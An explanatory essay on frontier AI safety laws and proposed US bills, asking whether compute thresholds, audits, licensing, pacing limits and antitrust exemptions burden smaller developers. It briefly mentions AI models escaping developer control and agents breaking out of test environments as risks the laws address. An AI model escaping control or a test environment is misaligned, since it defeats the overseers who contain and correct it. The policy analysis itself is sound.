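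The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 used developers' spending on computation, instead of their revenue, to decide which of them it covered. It would also have covered some much smaller models if their developers had distilled them from a frontier model, or trained them on the larger model's outputs. Such a model needed to cost only $5 million in computation, but its developer had to have spent over $100 million on training in total. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced these tests with California's and cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

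The amended act still differs from SB 53 in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident. A large developer must also register before operating a frontier model in New York, by filing a statement of who owns it and whom to contact, but it does not need a licence. Gluck notes that large developers also share the cost of running the programme. If the shares are equal, a company with $600 million in revenue will pay as much as one with $100 billion.

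Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to do so. The auditor checks whether the company complies with its own framework and can have no financial interest in the company, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. An audit is the kind of fixed cost that Erickson warned about, but start-ups below $500 million in revenue don't have to pay for one. The audit and framework duties begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

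Levi and colleagues see the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, calls them substantially harmonised and in effect a national standard. "Harmonised" better describes their coverage, because a company outside one of these laws will usually be outside all three. Covered companies have to deal with three sets of officials, but they can meet every reporting deadline by working to the shortest. KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government might challenge or override some of the laws.

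The EU AI Act covers far more companies. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than about 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, images or video. Its provider must document how it works, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The provider can argue that its model is safe enough to be exempt, but this takes time and legal work.

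The maximum fine is also harder on small companies because it is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 million in annual turnover could be fined three-quarters of it. The Commission has to keep its fines proportionate, so a small company is unlikely to pay the maximum, but an investor might still worry about it.

### How large a model has to be

Developers can estimate before training whether they will cross a threshold. For most language models, the computation needed for the main training run is roughly

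C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs

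6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

None of the American laws would apply to the smaller model. In the EU, its developer would have the basic duties but not those for systemic risk. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same data would use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but the model would need nearly three times as much computation to reach the American one. It is close in size to the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta released in 2024 and trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. SB 1047 would not have covered that Llama model either, and the concern about the bill's effect on Llama was about its successors.

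To cross 10^26 FLOP, the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens, or keep to 15 trillion tokens and train a model with 1.1 trillion parameters.

Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only the parameters in use. A trillion-parameter model that uses 40 billion parameters per token takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below even the EU's threshold for systemic risk. An entrant with an efficient design can therefore offer a very large model and still avoid the heaviest duties. It must add any later training to the total, including reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores for its answers.

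When California's legislature debated SB 53 in 2025, the only developers publicly known to have passed 10^26 FLOP were OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, both of which were well funded.

### Open weights, downstream developers and affiliates

The most serious complaint about SB 1047 was that it would discourage developers from publishing model weights. Critics often pointed to the shutdown rule, but Wiener largely addressed this by amending the bill. The final version required developers to be able to shut down copies and derivatives only if they controlled them.

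The rule on derivative models was harder to fix. It required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor versions adapted by others posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The blog Astral Codex Ten, apparently discussing an early draft, raised the possibility that a third party could spend tens of millions of dollars training someone's model further and leave the original developer responsible for the result. It called this an odd thing to do and said the law should rule it out. The final bill treated the result as the third party's own model once the extra training exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

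SB 1047's limit was generous to a small company adapting a model, but less favorable to the company that published it. Someone could have adapted a Meta model using almost as much computation as Meta had used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and Meta would still have had some responsibility for the outcome. Under the bill's "reasonable care" standard, Meta would not have been liable for everything that strangers did with its models. Still, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train away its safeguards, and a cautious legal department might well have advised against publishing. The critics' argument against the bill was sound on this point, though we can't know how Meta would have reacted because the bill was vetoed.

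SB 53 contains neither rule. Publishing a frontier model's weights counts as releasing the model, so the developer has to produce the same report as a company that keeps its weights private. But the framework's section on security concerns unreleased weights, and the deadline for reporting an incident runs from the day the developer discovers it, so a company that has published its weights doesn't break the law by failing to notice what someone else did with them.

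On the most natural reading, SB 53 also excludes downstream developers, even those adapting a model that already exceeds 10^26 FLOP, unless their own training exceeds that threshold. Whether a model is a frontier model depends on the total computation for its original training and later modifications, but whether a person is a frontier developer depends on how much computation that person has used or intends to use. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^25 of its own. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold, but the start-up's own contribution is below it, so on this reading the start-up is not a frontier developer. No court has yet ruled on the question.

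In the EU, the Commission's guidelines set the limit for downstream developers at one-third of the computation used to train the original model. For the 70-billion-parameter model above, that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Adapting it with a billion tokens of medical text, for example, takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or one five-thousandth of the limit. The Act also exempts providers of free, open-source models from most of the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. A developer that publishes a model like the largest Llama 3.1 therefore has all the duties of a developer that keeps its model closed.

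Small companies in Europe have already lost access to some open-weight models. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its next image-capable Llama models from the EU because it considered regulation there unpredictable. Its licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, also withheld rights from companies based in the EU. A start-up in Lyon could lose a free model this way even if no rule applied to the start-up itself. But the case is poor evidence about safety laws, because Meta's main dispute with European regulators at the time was over the use of personal data for training.

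Another complaint is that affiliates' revenue counts towards SB 53's $500 million threshold. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or indirectly. Suppose an investment firm controls both a logistics company with $480 million in revenue and an AI developer with $30 million. Their combined revenue exceeds $500 million, so the AI developer counts as large under the law even though it earns little itself.

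A developer has to count the revenue of any company that controls it. Venture capital firms typically hold minority stakes, which do not usually amount to control. A start-up with money from Google would therefore not normally have to count Google's revenue, while a Google subsidiary would. Without this rule, a large company could avoid the heavier duties by moving its AI work into a subsidiary with no sales. The rule matters only if the developer also trains a model above 10^26 FLOP, which would cost more than the developer's own annual revenue.

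The revenue test burdens new developers less than a spending test like SB 1047's. A new developer can raise $2 billion, spend most of it on chips and stay in the lighter tier until its revenue passes the threshold.

### Fixed thresholds and cheaper computing

Critics also argue that thresholds which cover only the largest companies today will cover ordinary companies later. A training run of 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $70 million in mid-2024. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $35 million in 2026 and less than $9 million in 2030. Many more companies could then afford to train a model above the threshold, and compliance would add proportionately more to their cost of entry.

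In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP of training compute by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They also found that more models would cross a fixed threshold each year than the year before. A threshold that moved with the frontier, covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, would add only about 14 to 16 models a year. The research group Epoch AI similarly concluded that regulators will have to either handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

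These forecasts support the critics on the direction of change, but they count models rather than developers, and one developer may release several models a year. Which developers a law covers also depends on its other conditions.

SB 1047 was less prone to this drift than the laws that replaced it. It covered only training runs costing over $100 million, so cheaper computing would have raised the amount of computation needed for coverage. On the same assumption about prices, $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and more than 10^27 in 2030. Critics of the bill quoted by the Carnegie Endowment feared that it would come to cover routine development while missing smaller models with dangerous abilities. The cost test addresses much of the first concern but worsens the second, because developers could train more capable models for less than $100 million as computing got cheaper.

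SB 53 has no cost test, so its lighter tier will grow as computing gets cheaper. New companies in this tier will have to publish release reports and report incidents, but those with less than $500 million in revenue still won't need a safety framework. The heavier tier will grow more slowly, as inflation and rising AI sales push more companies past the revenue threshold. The critics' argument that the rules will reach smaller developers over time is much stronger in the EU, where a company that crosses the compute threshold takes on the full duties whatever its revenue.

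Legislators can raise a threshold, but some have made this easier than others. California's Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendations on the definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, but not extend it to companies with fewer resources or far behind the frontier. The final law lacks that safeguard. New York gave its regulators broader rulemaking powers, and the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold or designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends updating thresholds regularly and using other measures alongside computation.

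Officials who can update a threshold can also lower it, which can work against small developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in implementing SB 53.

New York, unlike California, exempts accredited universities when they do academic research. The exemption has little effect now because hardly any university can spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run. It would matter more if the cost of such a run fell below $10 million, and California lawmakers may then want to copy it.

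A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 raised the opposite worry, that fixed thresholds miss some of the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of the computation used to train Claude had usually been too high. If estimates for other developers are also too high, forecasts based on them will have overstated how many models cross the thresholds.

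According to a post on the LessWrong forum, in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California's SB 53, and the company published a compliance framework for the law in December 2025. But the law requires release reports only for models above that threshold, so Anthropic could release a Claude model that is among the best in the world without having to publish a report on it.

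An entrant that learns to train as efficiently as Anthropic could compete near the frontier without falling under the American laws, so it is hard to see how those laws would shut it out. A less efficient entrant may be worse off. If it needs 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to match a model that the leader trained with 5 × 10^25, the law applies to the entrant's model but not to the leader's. The extra burden under SB 53 is small, though, while the entrant's revenue is below $500 million.

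Legislators who want to cover efficient models could lower the threshold to the EU's 10^25 FLOP. According to Kumar and Manning's forecast, that would roughly double the number of models covered by 2028. If legislators kept the revenue test, most of the additional duties would still fall on large companies. Without it, many more small developers would have to comply in full.

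## Proposals that go beyond disclosure

Several proposals put to Congress in 2026 would let the government stop or slow the most advanced models. None of them is law. The claim that regulation shuts out smaller developers is stronger against these proposals than against the disclosure laws, mainly because the proposals could delay a release. A developer that has to publish a report can write it while the engineers finish the model and still release the model on the planned date. If an official has to agree first, the developer no longer controls the date and may never get to release the model.

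| Proposal | Whom it covers | What it adds to disclosure | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers | Yearly audits for large developers, licensed assessors for the largest, emergency stop orders | In House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Frontier developers | Outside assessors and a power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed, with no Republican sponsor |
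| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release, with outside assessors | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, limits on the pace of progress, liability | Discussion draft |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developers above 10^25 FLOP | Outside evaluators, court orders to block a model | Circulated privately, leaked in October |

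### Whom the FRONTIER Act would cover

Six members of the House, three from each party, introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records the bill's referral to two committees the same day. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier developer and must publish a report on each new model. A frontier developer becomes a large developer if it also has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Large developers must publish a safety framework and have an independent audit every year. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

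The middle tier would apply to a well-funded newcomer sooner than California's full duties do. Suppose a company trains a model above the compute threshold, spends $1.2 billion over three years and earns $60 million in the latest year. In California it has only the lighter duties, because its revenue is below $500 million. Under the July bill it would need a framework and a yearly audit. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also counts spending on security and evaluation as AI development spending, so a developer that tests its models thoroughly would reach the next tier slightly sooner than one that tests less.

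In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, his colleague Scott Franklin said it covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and left start-ups alone. That is a fair description of who bears the heaviest duties. The bill would also let the Commerce Department raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds without Congress, which would directly address the problem of thresholds staying fixed as computing gets cheaper. But the emergency power to suspend a model applies to every frontier developer, including those with no revenue.

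Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte. Like the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, the new version would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none of the three would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The July version would have overridden state laws on frontier AI disclosure, audits and incident reports. A small frontier developer therefore loses the single national standard that the July version offered.

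### Prior approval

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licence that Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime. An earlier bill, proposed in 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have made testing by the Department of Energy compulsory. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that it would have applied to any developer whose computation exceeded a set amount.

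A small developer seeking approval would have to prepare test results, answer the regulator's questions and then wait, while still paying for its staff and chips. Suppose it spends $20 million a month and has $120 million in the bank. A three-month review would use up half of that money before the company had sold anything. If it had to return for approval after each major update, it would have to pay its expenses through another wait each time.

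When officials have the power to issue emergency stop orders, a developer can release its model unless they intervene. The July FRONTIER Act would allow a provisional order lasting up to 45 days and a final one lasting up to 90, renewable only if the Commerce Secretary makes a new finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A company that faced both for their full length would lose about four and a half months, or $89 million in this example, and might well go out of business. But few companies would face an order. If the chance were one in a hundred, the expected cost would be about $900,000, compared with $60 million for a three-month review required of every applicant. The developer could also request a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

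Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how an approval system for AI might work. A developer would need permission twice, first to start a very large training run and then to release the resulting model. The first requirement might save a small company from spending money on a model it could never sell. But the company would probably have to reserve chips before it knew whether it could use them. A large company whose application stalled could use its chips for another project or rent them to customers.

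Salvador would apply the system only to the largest AI projects. He sees the regulatory burden as one of the main difficulties, along with finding a way to let safe models skip most of the process. Letting them skip it would help companies that are catching up. If a newcomer's model has no dangerous abilities that approved models lack, there is little reason to make it wait as long as they did. The newcomer would still have to pay for tests to show this, and its safeguards might be weaker than the leader's even if its model is no more capable.

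In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence, Gailmard and colleagues (2024) compare licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing. They argue that the aims of AI regulation often conflict, and licensing is a clear example because a rule meant to make AI safer may leave fewer companies competing to supply it. They also question whether government has the technical expertise to run such schemes. A shortage of experts matters for entry because applicants will wait longer, and the agency may rely on the leading companies to tell it what a good application looks like. Guha and colleagues have more confidence in collecting reports of harm and in public oversight of auditors.

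However, free release may no longer be the right comparison for a licensing law. The government blocked Anthropic's newest models in June without one, and Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the administration's method "terrible" and "ad hoc" and wants a formal power that a developer could quickly challenge in court. Published criteria and a right of appeal help a start-up more than a company whose chief executive has direct access to the White House, so a licensing law could conceivably make entry easier than it is now.

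Approval would be hardest on open-weight models, because nobody can recall published weights and a cautious official therefore has good reason to delay or refuse. The AI Kill Switch Act raises the same problem. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026). Unless that duty covered only copies the developer controls, as SB 1047's did, these developers could not publish their weights and still comply.

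### Outside audits and embedded evaluators

Unlike an auditor, who visits once a year to check what a company has written down, an embedded evaluator stays at the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to giving outside assessors continuing, employee-like access. He named METR, a research group that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable assessor. The assessors would check how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products, and would report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and he asked governments to require other frontier companies to provide the same access.

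Four embedded evaluators would be one for every ten employees at a company of 40 people, and one for every thousand at a company of 4,000. Each needs a desk, accounts and a security check, and engineers have to stop work to answer questions. A small developer also gives up some secrecy. Its main asset may be a cheaper way of training models, and an evaluator who learns it may later work for a competitor. Large companies run that risk too, but they also have customers, data centres and brands, which a departing evaluator cannot take to a competitor.

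The July FRONTIER Act would spare entrants most of this, because only top-tier developers would have to hire a licensed assessor with access to their records at any time. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) praises the idea of independent monitors and says that legislation should make it "a requirement of all companies". If Schiff meant that literally, the headcount problem would apply to real start-ups.

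The SAFE AI Act draft, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would use government evaluators, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on private ones. Government evaluators could spare a small company the fee if taxpayers covered it, but the evaluation would still interrupt the company's work. Private assessors charge a fee and may also have a waiting list. If the government licenses only two or three of them, they can charge a great deal and serve their biggest clients first. Gomez raised a similar concern, using credit-rating firms as his example. The July bill asked Congress's auditors to report yearly on the market for assessors and their independence.

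Making it easy to become an assessor would lower the price of audits, which would help start-ups on tight budgets, but it could also lower the standard, which would be bad for safety. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, quoted by Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, expects them to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

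Some of this is happening without Congress. A White House group called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues report. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). If the other frontier developers comply, they would share the advantage Karpf saw for Anthropic, that of already doing what a law would require.

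### Sacks's objection to the 10^25 threshold

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, made the most specific version of the claim about smaller developers. On 17 October, a day after Politico published Anthropic's draft, he asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the draft's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the current text "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

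Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had again called for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* summarises his argument that the leading models take roughly 10^27 FLOP to train, so the proposed threshold is about 100 times too low for a law aimed at them. He argues that it would cover smaller firms and independent developers whose models are much less capable, and that the leading companies would gain an advantage because they could absorb the costs more easily.

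Sacks is right about the direction. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $3.5 million now. If the price of computing keeps halving every two years, the same run will cost less than $1 million in 2030, which a start-up could pay from its first round of investment.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration. The typical AI start-up rents access to someone else's model or adapts an open-weight one rather than training its own on this scale. Even a company that trains a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch can stay below the threshold. A bill's reach also depends on whether it has a revenue or spending test. Without one, the threshold would eventually cover many of the companies Sacks has in mind.

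His figure for the leading models is also open to doubt, because Kaplan disclosed that some of Anthropic's frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP. A law that started at 10^27 would not cover those models. The lower threshold covers them, but it also covers less efficient developers whose models are much less capable. No single compute threshold separates the two groups, which is a reason to add a test of capability or revenue instead of debating where to set the threshold.

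Anthropic has given no clear answer to this objection. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied to critics of the draft in a post that Mowshowitz reproduces. He addressed four criticisms from people who wanted a stronger bill, concerning state laws, the power to block models, the level of harm that would justify blocking, and how the rules could change later. The "risk thresholds" he discussed were numbers of deaths and dollars of damage, which Anthropic had copied from California, not amounts of computation. He said it was probably time to revisit them. Six weeks later, Sacks was still objecting to the 10^25 computation threshold.

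Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, and adds that strict liability rules take effect in the European Union on 9 December. Under liability, companies don't have to wait for permission, but the cost of insurance could still put small companies at a disadvantage. The SAFE AI Act draft combines the two approaches, with government power to block a model and liability for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties.

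### The complaint that Anthropic's draft was too weak

Safety advocates attacked the same draft for nearly the opposite reason. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend the model.

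Hashim added that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone, which he said made him "viscerally angry". The draft would also override several state laws without letting officials set new standards, so Hashim concluded that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. He thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its concern for safety.

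A company spokesperson had defended the draft as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). But Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the section on state laws to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He defended requiring a court's approval as a guard against abuse, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

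Sacks and the safety advocates can both be right, because he objected that the draft covered too many companies and they objected that it could do too little to any of them. A broad, weak law makes many small developers file some paperwork and pay an evaluator, but it seldom keeps a model off the market. A narrow, strict law exempts most start-ups but could ruin the occasional one that reaches the frontier. That risk matters more for how many developers can compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic's draft posed less of it than the MONITOR Act would.

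Groups other than the leading companies also want strict rules. On 16 September, a month before the leak, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute wrote to the Senate. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked for binding safety standards set by "the government, not AI companies", compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. These organisations don't sell AI models and would gain nothing from a start-up's failure. Their proposals could still shut start-ups out if Congress wrote the thresholds badly.

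### Limits on the pace of progress

In a September essay, Amodei asked frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". In November he proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without human involvement), and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. In October, Cimino had said the ideas on pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law.

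Hashim and colleagues quote a provision of the draft SAFE AI Act that would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, require companies to state and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to a frontier model. CAISI could also require specific levels of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

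For a developer trying to catch up, the form of the limit matters more than its strictness. Suppose one could measure capability with a single score, a generous assumption. Let E be the entrant's score, L the leader's, and g the yearly growth rate of each. After t years the entrant's score as a share of the leader's is

(E / L) × ((1 + g_E) / (1 + g_L))^t

If the law holds both the leader and the entrant to 10 per cent growth a year, the fraction in brackets is 1, and an entrant that starts at half the leader's level stays at half. If the limit binds only the leader and the entrant can grow by 40 per cent a year, the entrant catches up in just under three years. Catching up is usually faster than leading, because the follower can learn from published research and copy what works. A uniform limit on growth removes that advantage, so it would protect the leading companies even if they obeyed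 it and had asked for it in good faith.

A ceiling, by contrast, would bar every company from releasing a model above a certain level of capability until the safety tests are ready. The leader would have to stop there while others caught up, which would be much better for entrants and worse for the leader. Limits on inputs such as computation fall somewhere in between. They hardly affect a small company that cannot afford to reach the limit, but they favour developers who already have efficient methods, because an entrant could not make up for cruder ones by buying chips beyond the limit.

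Limits on automated research might also burden small developers more than they appear to. A company with 3,000 researchers can keep people in charge of every experiment and still run many, while one with 30 may rely on AI agents to do the work of staff it cannot hire. If a rule requires a person to review each step, the small company loses a larger share of its output.

### The antitrust exemption

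Sacks asked why AI companies that want to slow down need the government's approval, a question that Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, treats as exposing a bluff. A single company doesn't need approval. Anthropic could legally delay its next model tomorrow, though it would probably lose customers to rivals that carried on. But it would take a legal risk by agreeing with OpenAI and Google that all of them will delay, because American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

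A good motive is a weak defence for an agreement not to compete. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids led to careless work and endangered the public. The Court replied that arguments that an industry is better off without competition should be made to Congress, which can grant an exemption. AI companies that want to coordinate the pace of development are in much the same position.

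A slowdown that bound only the leading companies would help small developers, but the leaders might use their talks about it to settle who stays ahead. To agree on a pace, they would have to discuss what each is training, how capable it will be and when it will be released, and companies that know their rivals' plans can avoid competing hard. They could agree on growth limits that preserve their current positions, then ask the government to apply the same limits to everyone else. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company's commercial advantage is its lead over competitors, and if the plan is designed to preserve that lead, Gomez's charge of a cartel is hard to dismiss, though Amodei may have meant only that no company should lose out by being careful.

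Cooperation on safety can even reduce safety. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had started with legitimate technical meetings. AI developers with an antitrust exemption could likewise settle on a modest testing standard and stop trying to outdo each other, which would undo the "race to the top" that Amodei says he wants.

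A regulator could avoid this problem by setting the limits itself, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes. Companies that each obey a government order have not made an agreement with one another, so they need far less protection from antitrust law. The leading companies would still have influence, because CAISI would depend on them for much of its information, but entrants could comment on a public rule or challenge it in court. If Congress instead granted an antitrust exemption, it could require officials to attend the meetings, require that smaller developers be admitted, and set the exemption to expire after a year or two.

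Congress could also exempt only the exchange of safety information from antitrust law. Schiff and the Republican senator Jim Banks have proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill on collaboration against AI security risks. The text on GovInfo uses the definition of the antitrust laws in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That law lets companies share details of computer attacks without antitrust liability, but does not allow them to fix prices, divide up markets or exchange plans for future competition. With an exemption on the same terms, Anthropic could warn a start-up that its agents had found a way out of a test environment, but an agreement with OpenAI on release dates would remain illegal.

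## What compliance costs beside hardware and staff

Published estimates of a developer's cost of complying with AI rules of this kind run from less than $20,000 a year to about €1.4 million per model. Even the highest is small for a company that spends hundreds of millions on one model. For a ten-person team that rents its chips, similar duties could take a fifth of the budget, though no law now in force imposes most of them on a model as small as theirs. Most of the people who made these estimates had either proposed or opposed the rules, and several priced drafts that later changed.

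### Estimates in hours

In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked several leading language models to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. He did this in June 2025, while the bill was still before the legislature. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so the first year's work would take between about half and one and a half full-time employees.

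The text Rinehart used was stricter than the final New York law. It required regular outside audits and five years of detailed test records, and it barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. The amended act has no audit requirement. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a developer can also put the information required for a release report in a system card, which OpenAI, Anthropic and others already issue with new models. Rinehart's estimate of hours therefore probably overstates the work the final law adds for those companies, though a newcomer that has never written a system card has more to do.

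He had tried the method three months earlier in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), where he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers. For a reporting rule that the Commerce Department had proposed, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140, a fourfold spread. Rinehart concluded that official estimates are probably too low, although ChatGPT's estimate was below the official one. Because the rule was only a proposal, the models had no timesheets from a company that had done the work, and Rinehart himself calls the estimates "heroic".

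The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024) would take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. A company would have had to notify the department every quarter if it trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or acquired a very large computing cluster. It would then have had 30 days to answer questions about its safety tests, its security and who held the model's weights. The department expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced".

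Dividing 5,000 hours among 15 companies gives 333 hours each. This is the lowest average the estimate allows, though the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) treated it as the department's maximum. If only five companies had to report, they would average 1,000 hours each. After surveying its members, the Chamber said the estimate understated the work, which would involve engineers, lawyers and the staff who forecast demand for computing. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) said the department "vastly underestimates" the time. Neither group offered its own number, although their members were best placed to supply one. Both used the complaint to ask for less frequent reports. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025, and the rule never took effect.

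Rinehart found one estimate in dollars. Peko Wan, the head of Pundi X, told a trade publication that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. If the work took 333 hours, that would be at least $1,700 an hour, so she must have expected it to take much longer. Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency, and the rule was unlikely to apply to it.

Official estimates of paperwork are unreliable in general and can be too low or too high. Rinehart reports that Congress's auditors reviewed 200 of them in 2018 and found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

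Converting hours into dollars requires a wage. California's economists used $56.40 an hour when they estimated the cost of new privacy rules. That is the average for office staff, compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61). Rinehart also quotes a market rate of $148 an hour for a cybersecurity consultant. The last column of the table assumes $1,000 an hour, as if an expensive outside lawyer did all the work.

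| Estimate, per company | Hours | At $56.40 | At $148 | At $1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal reporting rule, official figure | 333 | $18,800 | $49,300 | $333,000 |
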